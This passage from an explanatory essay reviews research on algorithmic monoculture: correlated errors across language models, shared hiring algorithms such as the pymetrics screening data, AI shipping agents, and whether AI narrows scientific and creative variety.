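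This is weak evidence that people were not influenced. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus also combines forecasts with a weighted median, which barely moves if a few people copy an AI model. The comparison covers only the first few months of ChatGPT, so it cannot show what happens after forecasters have used such tools for years.

The models may instead have learned their errors from people. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average errors on five topics correlated with the models' at 0.87. Both overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points. The resemblance disappeared in later questions, but with only five topics, that change could easily be chance. If the earlier resemblance is real, a person who asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer with the same mistake as her own.

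### Hard questions and apparent agreement

Two models can fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that earlier studies did not properly account for this. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study of the two leaderboards.

Suppose two models answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each gets 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones wrong. Within each group, a model is equally likely to get a question wrong whether or not the other does.

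| | Questions | Each model gets wrong | Both get wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 35 | 24.5 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 25 |

Suppose two models each get 40% of 100 questions wrong, and their errors are related only through the difficulty of the questions. Based on these error rates alone, we would expect both models to be wrong on 16 questions. If they are both wrong on 25, the correlation between their errors is 0.375, which comes entirely from question difficulty.

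A similar problem affects the choice among wrong answers. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia is more likely to say Sydney than Perth. If people who err choose among three wrong answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two people who err independently will agree 54% of the time. That is much closer to Helm's 60% than the 33% expected if they chose at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that some questions are harder than others and that some wrong answers are closer to the truth.

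Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing. They estimated the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model, used these to predict how often each model should succeed, and checked whether the models agreed more than predicted. On Helm, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But the estimates of difficulty came from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, they found almost no excess agreement, because the method classified the questions those models got wrong as hard. As they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. The corn pathologists of 1970 also needed normal lines for comparison.

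Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of question difficulty and model ability can explain any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to choose and justify which similarities they treat as normal. They also need a varied set of models, so shared errors are hardest to measure when nearly all the models share them.

The excess agreement also holds on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models clustered more by developer and model family than by skill in particular subjects. The Helm data do not show whether the models share hidden weaknesses or whether the same questions are just hard for all of them, so the 60% figure is poor evidence of a common cause.

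A customer who uses three models as backups for one another gets no protection on hard questions if all three fail on them, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. A model with different training might catch mistakes that come from shared training, but it would not help with a question that no available information can answer.

### Comparing models with people

People can provide a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

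The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. To see how much of this correlation came from the difficulty of the sentence pairs, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs that people had disagreed about to a similar extent. The average correlation fell to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the correlation, though some pairs may be hard for language models in ways that don't make people disagree.

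A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent models would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

People did better on the same measure. Ten human answers were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones on these sentences, and to 4.8 and 4.0 on two other sets. Those figures imply correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. But the comparison favours people, because the majority human answer was counted as correct. Kohli also drew each human answer at random from everyone's answers to that item, which removes the effect of any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across many items. For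 forecasting, Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

Human experts who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and combining their outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested whether such programs fail independently. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version was tested a million times. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.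 Although the programmers made their decisions separately, they had all worked on the same problem from the same specification.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 suppliers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition mathematics problems. The best single model got 83.6% right. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), so even someone who always knew which model to trust would have got only 94.8% right.

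Chen calculated how often all the models should fail together given the correlations between pairs. Two versions of the calculation gave 2.1% and 2.3%, less than half the actual rate, probably because every model fails on a few of the problems. Those problems hardly affect the correlation between two models, but they account for almost all the cases where a large group fails together. Adding a sixty-eighth model of the same kind would probably not help solve them.

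A mistake in the answer key would look the same as a question that every model gets wrong, and with only 17 such problems, a few mistakes would matter. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this possibility in a different test, which asked small models for rough numerical estimates. An audit marked 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by about 5%. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers from different models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

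Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that every model would otherwise get wrong, because some models guess correctly. If twenty models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is only 0.3%. Among 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When he removed the options from 79 such questions and had the models write their own answers, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Doctors and programmers seldom choose from a list that includes the right answer, so the second result is a better guide to how models would fail in such work.

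### Ways to make models differ

Buying from different companies reduces the correlation, but usually not by much.

| Test | Correlation within a company or model family | Correlation between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| True and false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |

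The last row comes from 15 open-weight models. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a claim was true, using the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family only slightly lowered the share of false claims classified as true for both models, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

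The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate from 20% to 17% reduces that share slightly more. Choosing a less accurate model because it comes from another company can therefore easily increase the share of false claims that both models accept.

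Chen found the same problem with voting. A vote among three models of unequal quality was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on easier questions, and 10 points less accurate on harder ones. When the models were similarly accurate, however, a vote among three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best one.

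Kohli reworded the task, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, but the nine models were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

Selecting models for their differences may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the text that 38 models from 20 providers wrote in response to 100 open-ended prompts. The comparison used a compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models' responses take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, they share a lot of structure. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the characters and compressed the responses again to discount similarities that came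 only from length or the characters used.

The models that differed most on this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. Tieman and Markou picked the 200 most varied groups of five models from about half a million possible groups. A majority of the five gave a wrong answer on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally capable groups chosen at random. The gain was modest for such a wide search, partly because the 38 models varied little.

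Some models do seem to fail independently on some tasks. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini performed best on 62 tasks, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.12, while eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Yet in Kohli's test, Claude and Gemini were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60. The tasks differed, and the versions of the models may have too, so a customer has to test models on her own work rather than assume that two which fail independently on one job will do so on another.

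It is difficult to measure how often models make the same mistakes when nobody knows the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. They give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and the tester doesn't need to know which claim is false. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are the mistakes most likely to be taken for knowledge.

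People are another source of variety. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that groups combining physicians and language models made the most accurate diagnoses from written cases. Researchers have also tried to make a model's errors offset human ones, for example by prompting it to work out whether human forecasts are too high or too low and then err in the opposite direction (*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, 2026).

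If the true probability is 60% and people say 50%, a model that says 70% brings the average to 60%. But if the true probability is 40%, the same answer from the model increases the error from 10 points to 20. The method therefore works only if the model can recognise human errors, and Spiro's results suggest that it may share many of them.

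## What happens when every decision-maker uses the same algorithm

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and decisions can become even more alike if every decision-maker adopts the same algorithm. Each has a good reason to adopt it if it is more accurate than their own judgement. Most research on the effects concerns hiring, where several firms choose among the same applicants. A shared algorithm can leave those firms with worse employees under ordinary conditions, even if it is better than any firm's own recruiters.

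### A better ranking that finds fewer good people

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the applicants or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms' recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

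In a small example, two firms each hire one of three applicants. One applicant is excellent and the other two are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiters rank the excellent one first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever she is in the algorithm's top two, which is 85% of the time.

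If both firms use their own recruiters, the firm that goes first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm has a 70% chance of hiring her. Its recruiters have a 60% chance of ranking her first and a 20% chance of ranking her second, and in half of the cases where she is second, the person above her has already taken the other job. One of the two firms therefore hires her 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of the time.

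| Chance that a firm hires her | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

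In this example, both firms adopt the algorithm if it ranks her first more than two-thirds of the time. But they find her more often than they did with their recruiters only if it ranks her first more than 76% of the time. Between those figures, adopting the better technology leaves both firms worse off. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its recruiters, in which case they find her 91% of the time. This is better than both firms using the algorithm unless the algorithm is perfect.

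Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result under two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the other firm has used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. Only some standard models of error meet these conditions. In one model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with fifteen applicants, it can help.

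The losses may be small. In one case with three applicants, the firms' combined result was about 4% worse than with recruiters. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Such losses would be hard to notice. Corn growers in 1970 could see their plants dying, but a firm that hires a slightly weaker applicant usually doesn't learn about the better one it missed.

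*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) concludes that this kind of monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In its model, firms choose among several rankings, some shared and some independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) reports that the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach by their own choices. That guarantee is not very reassuring by itself, but the gap is usually much smaller.

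### When separate rankings find the best applicants

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) compares shared and separate algorithms in a market with many firms. An applicant's score is her true value plus a random error. Every firm makes offers to applicants who score above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. With separate algorithms, an applicant has several chances to clear the cutoff and needs to clear it at only one firm. The cutoff must therefore be higher, because the number of jobs is the same.

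If very large errors are rare enough, separate algorithms become almost perfect as the number of firms grows. Suppose one applicant is worth 10 and another 9, and the error in each score is equally likely to be anything from −2 to +2. A single shared score puts the weaker applicant ahead 28% of the time. If ten firms score each applicant separately, the weaker applicant's highest score beats the stronger one's only about 2.4% of the time. With enough firms, the stronger applicant's highest score gets close to 12 and the weaker one's close to 11.

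If very large errors are more common, separate algorithms can do worse than a shared one. Suppose 5% of scores are flukes that put an applicant above everyone else, regardless of merit. With ten firms, 40% of applicants get at least one fluke, and with sixty firms, 95% do. The firms are then hiring almost at random. As in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, more judges mean more chances for a bad choice to be accepted.

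Applicants may have other reasons to prefer a shared ranking. Hedden and Raghavan point out that anyone who gets an offer under it gets one from every firm, so she can take the job she likes best. Under separate rankings, people who send more applications tend to get better jobs, which favours those with more money to spend on applying.

### How a shared record stops people from trying things

These hiring models hold accuracy fixed, but people also learn from results over time, and they see results only for the options somebody tries. Hedden and Raghavan reject most objections to monoculture, but they think the risk of too little exploration is perhaps the most compelling objection.

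In the model, people arrive one after another and choose between two options, each with an unknown chance of success. Everyone starts with the same small sample of results for both options. Each person takes the option with the better record so far, and nobody tries the other one just to learn about it. Similarly, no one wants to buy a car that is probably worse just to inform future customers. Computer scientists call this choice *greedy* and the problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after slot machines.

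Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%, but in the first five trials of each, A succeeds twice and B three times. Their records are 40% and 60%, so the next person takes B. As more people take B, its record settles near 50%. Unless an unlucky run pulls B's record below 40%, nobody tries A again, and A's record stays at 40%. Early bad luck can therefore rule out a good option permanently, whereas a bad option's early good luck tends to be corrected because people keep using it and see more results.

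In a monoculture, everyone sees one record of all the results. In a *polyculture*, decision-makers rely on different algorithms, and people belong to separate groups that each see only their own group's results after the starting sample. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, an observer who pools all the results at the end fails to identify the better option more often in a monoculture than in a polyculture.

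The proof relies on greedy choosers eventually settling on one option for good. For a given starting sample, let *w* be the chance that a group settles on the worse option. With a single record, the observer's chance of failing approaches *w*. With *k* separate groups, the observer learns which option is better if at least one group settles on each, because both options then keep producing results. If every group settles on the better option, its pooled record ends up higher than the worse option's. In the long run, the observer can fail only if every group settles on the worse option, which has probability *w* to the power of *k*.

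If *w* is 0.2, a single shared record leads everyone to abandon the better option one time in five. With five separate groups, the chance that all five abandon it is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about one in 3,000.

The shared starting sample can weaken this protection. Suppose half of all starting samples lead to no mistakes, while the other half mislead, giving each group a 40% chance of settling on the worse option. Each group still fails 20% of the time overall, but all five now fail together in about 0.5% of cases, sixteen times as often as before. The five groups still do far better than a single shared record.

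However, the theorem concerns what an observer could find out, not how well the groups do. On average, one group in five still settles on the worse option, and there is a 67% chance that at least one does. Those groups gain only if they can see what the others found and copy it. But if all the groups pool their results from the start, they are back to one shared record, so they have to stay separate long enough to try different things before they compare. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had argued similarly in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that if scientists share every result at once, some early bad luck can lead the whole community to drop a good theory.

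Hiring is a less extreme case, because two firms cannot hire the same person. Even firms that share a ranking have to hire people further down the list and learn something about them. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Firms with separate starting information still hired better people than firms with an ordinary shared algorithm, and their combined results showed more accurately who the best candidates were.

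### Who would maintain the separate opinions

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture "may not be such a bad thing after all". Their main reason is that a vendor could combine many algorithms into one ensemble and give it to every firm. In a simulation with 1,000 applicants, firms that shared the average of all their estimates hired better people than firms that each used only their own. Both did better than firms that shared an ordinary algorithm. In the 200-round simulation, the ensemble led to much better hiring than separate algorithms, and its results identified the best candidates about as well as theirs did.

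These simulations assume that firms keep producing separate estimates. In the 1,000-applicant simulation, each firm's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the errors of a ten-firm average have a standard deviation of 0.158. If one firm stops assessing applicants and uses the average of the other nine, that figure rises by only about 5%, to 0.167. The firm saves the whole cost of its assessments and bears only a small part of the harm. The other firms have the same incentive to stop, just as American states have an incentive to wait for each other's policy experiments.

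A vendor could fund ten separate assessments by charging the firms. But it would save money by building ten versions from the same data. Those versions would tend to share mistakes, and the firms might not be able to tell. Hedden and Raghavan concede that an ensemble may be impractical, since asking every hiring manager for an opinion could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

The ensemble also does not solve the problem in their theorem. The groups in the theorem all start with the same sample, so they have no separate knowledge to combine at first. Combining their results as they arrive creates the shared record that fails. The ensemble did well in the hiring simulation because the firms began with different information.

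Competition may preserve some variety without a vendor. If every rival uses the same algorithm, a firm has a reason to pay for its own source of information, because it can find good people whom the others overlook. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a monoculture can therefore last only if it is accurate enough to leave little for newcomers to gain. But in the two-firm example, a firm that goes back to its recruiters lowers its own chance of hiring the excellent applicant from 42.5% to 40.5%, while its rival's chance rises to 50.5%. The two firms gain overall, but the one that supplies the independent judgement loses. Competition is a better safeguard when a firm can cheaply add new information to the shared ranking instead of replacing it.

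A single platform can also explore on purpose, often by adding a bonus to options it has little data on, so that it tries them before dismissing them. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already show some options they don't expect to be the best. A small share of users who ignore recommendations or like taking risks can also explore enough for everyone.

This is the strongest of Hedden and Raghavan's replies, because nobody has to maintain rival algorithms. But the operator must be willing to give some customers a worse result today, much as a robotaxi company tries new software on part of its fleet. The operator also decides what counts as success. A hiring platform that measures recruiters' clicks will learn which profiles attract clicks, but may never learn who would have done the job well.

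### When prices undo a shared preference

A shared preference may not last if crowding makes the favourite less attractive. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each had to ship one load a day for 30 days. The agents used commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent read a list of trucking companies that included prices and reliability information, then ranked its top three.

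The agents made similar choices from the start. On the first day, OpenAI's models sent between 34 and 38 of the 50 requests to the same one of twenty carriers, and the other companies' models also chose it most often. They may have recognised a good carrier. But the average load weighed 16 tons and no carrier could handle more than 70 tons a day, so even the largest could take only about four such loads.

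The outcome depended on the market's rules. If a carrier was full, the load went to the agent's second choice and then its third. Carriers also changed their prices every day, so one that received requests for three times its capacity charged 20% more the next day, up to a limit. Agents then tried cheaper carriers, including newcomers without ratings. Within 30 days, the newcomers' ratings had come close to their true reliability. High prices at the popular carriers thus led agents to explore, which greedy choosers otherwise fail to do.

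Ezaki and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the remaining concentration. Showing how much capacity each carrier had left cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus. Shuffling the list of carriers and showing which ones were popular had no clear effect. Neither did splitting the shippers among the three companies' models, which fits the evidence that different models often make similar choices. However, with five to ten runs per condition, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

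For two of the three companies' models, concentration rose steeply once agents could choose from more than about ten carriers, while for Anthropic's it stayed flat. A platform can therefore create variety by showing each customer a different short list, even if all the customers would choose the same way.

In this simulation, a carrier's reliability affected its ratings but never whether a load arrived. The simulation therefore tests whether a market can relieve crowding, but not whether it can correct a shared mistake about quality. Hiring also has weaker safeguards than this freight market. Screening software does not raise an overlooked applicant's score when she would accept lower pay, and employers usually cannot see how many offers a popular applicant already has.

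### Applicants screened by one vendor

The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, some of whom had earlier proposed the component-sharing hypothesis. The paper uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

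The games measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The models recommended about 58% of applicants on average, and employers were unlikely to consider the others. An applicant could play the games only once every 330 days, so someone who applied for several jobs in that period was assessed on the same results each time.

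Rejections tended to fall on the same people. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If every position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected by all ten.

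The researchers found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two of those positions under the same model would get the same score both times. Few applicants were in this situation, however. Most of the repeated rejections came from different models that scored the same game results similarly.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if each company decided independently. The researchers suggest in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) that this contrast shows why market concentration matters.

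The comparison is limited because the earlier experimenters designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in how well they suit a job. Even four independent recruiters would tend to reject the same unsuitable person, so repeated rejections could come from real differences between applicants, just as language models can fail together because some questions are hard. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, and Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that the paper contains no causal evidence. The shared vendor plausibly caused some of the excess rejections, but nobody knows how many.

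Employers that shared the vendor pymetrics still used different models, because each supplied its own employees as examples. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of these models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants had to apply widely to benefit. When the researchers simulated applications to jobs that similar people had sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

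Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared hiring algorithm leaves the same number of applicants without work and mainly changes who they are. This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture increases unemployment, but the same people could still be rejected repeatedly. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that they would be, because a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and experience. The pymetrics games were less likely to do so, since an applicant's results stayed the same for most of a year.

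The vendor's records also show that an audit of all positions combined can miss bias in individual ones. Across all positions, no racial group had a recommendation rate below four-fifths of the highest group's, the usual threshold for concern in American employment law. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the rate for Black applicants was below that threshold by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions with enough data, and the rate for Asian applicants was in 5.3%. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants'. The vendor had tried to remove such bias from each model, and its published analysis, which pooled the positions, had found no problem.

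### What one dataset cannot repair

Even if all the employers in a market depend on one dataset, a vendor could train a different model on it for each employer. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked when this would keep the models from all failing the same person. The answer depends on where the models' mistakes come from.

Training often involves random choices, such as a model's starting values. If those choices cause a model to misclassify an applicant, another training run may produce one that classifies her correctly. Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated runs on the same data can sharply reduce the chance that every model misclassifies her, provided the training method is *replicable*. A replicable method nearly always produces the same model from a fresh sample of data if the random choices stay the same, so most of its mistakes must come from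 those choices, which the vendor can vary.

Repeated runs do not help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a well-qualified group that looks unusual to the model, and the model can recognise members of this group only if its data include at least one. If the data include none, every run will fail to recognise them.

| Applicants in the shared dataset | Chance that none belongs to the group |
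| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 7,000 | 0.09% |

When the training data includes no one from the group, every model may reject the group's members, whether the vendor trains one model or a hundred. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data can fix this. In the example, the training data needs about 2,300 more applicants for each tenfold reduction in the chance of missing the group.

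If five firms each collect data on 1,000 different applicants, the chance that all five miss the group is 0.7%, the same as if they shared one dataset of 5,000. If they all buy the same dataset of 1,000 instead, they have looked at fewer people in total, and the chance rises to 37% even if each firm trains its own model.

This calculation assumes that the data are a random sample of applicants. The problem is harder when a model learns from a firm's current employees, because adding more employee records will not bring in people the firm never hires. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do.

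The average position in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications, of which the model would reject about 1,000. An employer that let through 2% of those rejected would consider 20 more people. If 1% of the rejected applicants belonged to an overlooked group, a single employer would have only an 18% chance of considering anyone from that group. Across all 1,746 positions, the same policy would let through about 35,000 people, including roughly 350 from the group. A shared vendor could therefore discover a mistake that few employers would find alone, but only if the employers agreed to consider people its software had rejected and reported how those people performed.

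## Whether AI use narrows what scientists and writers try

Scientists cannot learn from ideas that nobody tests. If AI draws them towards the same few ideas, they have fewer to select from. This could happen even if AI makes every researcher better at the job, because individual attempts can improve while becoming more alike.

Suppose ten chemists are each looking for a new catalyst. Without AI, each tries a different approach with an independent 10% chance of working. With AI, each approach has a 15% chance, but some chemists choose the same one and so succeed or fail together.

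| | Different approaches | Chance for each chemist | Chance that anyone succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| With AI, some convergence | 7 | 15% | 68% |
| With AI, strong convergence | 2 | 15% | 28% |

Each chemist gains from using AI whatever the others do, but the group gains only if it keeps at least seven approaches. Whether AI helps the group therefore depends on how much it narrows the search compared with how much it improves each attempt.

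### Papers that use AI as a method

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in six natural sciences. A language model, initially trained on examples from AI journals and conferences, identified papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total, and agreed well with human experts on a sample.

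Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the others. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers.

To measure breadth, they used another model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which work like map coordinates that place papers on similar subjects close together. From each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, found the centre of each set, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. The AI papers covered a narrower range in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.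 One outlying paper can distort this measure, but a second measure, of how evenly papers were distributed across topics, also showed the AI papers to be more concentrated.

The most likely reason AI use narrows what scientists study is that AI needs data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI disproportionately on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's original impact and funding made almost no difference. They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Many people were building on the same popular result but building less on each other's work.

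Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, reached a similar result with 227 million works in 46 fields. They separated research that used AI as a method from research that only mentioned it, and found that the AI-based work was concentrated in fewer topics. It also had more citations and, in most fields, more retractions.

Neither comparison shows that AI made science narrower. Papers that use electron microscopes probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't, but electron microscopes did not make biology narrower. A narrow set of AI papers narrows a field only if their authors would otherwise have studied more varied topics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data, such as image classifiers, also predates ChatGPT, so their result is little evidence of what happens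 when scientists ask a language model what to study.

### Whole fields since ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models had made whole fields less varied after 2022 by measuring how much the technical terms in pairs of papers overlapped. The study used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The overlap hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers became more alike, but that trend began long before ChatGPT, as the field gathered around deep learning, and it has slowed slightly since 2021.

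Much of the apparent sharp convergence among biomedical papers after 2022 came from journals standardising their statements about licences, data and authors' contributions. When the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, the trend came close to the steady trends in physics and mathematics. However, the measure of difference between papers could miss some narrowing within a specialty, because two random papers share so few terms that it is always near its maximum.

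Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found signs that scientists' work was broadening. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022, a rise well above the earlier trend.

Zheng and colleagues also found that papers had spread more evenly over some 3,000 topics, and that scientists who left their main field were moving into a wider variety of fields. This suggests that scientists were not becoming more alike as they each became broader, as could happen if every biologist took up the same branch of engineering. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI explored the most. They had already done so before 2023, but the gap then widened, so AI may have helped people who were already adventurous.

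Together, these two studies make a large loss of variety by 2025 unlikely. They cannot rule out a later loss, because papers published in 2025 often report projects chosen two or three years earlier.

### Stories that begin with an AI's idea

Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, because the researcher decides who gets AI. In the most influential one, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone. A second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help from AI.

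| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating (such as whether it could become a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Writers who scored lower on a word-association test of creativity gained the most from AI, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing. The increase in similarity is small in points but equals about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but readers as a group have a narrower range of stories to choose from.

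Most later experiments also found that AI use narrows what people produce. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety when people created things with AI.

The loss of variety seems to depend on which part of the work people hand over to AI. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received AI-generated metaphors, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. The figures below are the average similarity between a metaphor and the others in its group, so a lower figure means more variety.

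| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

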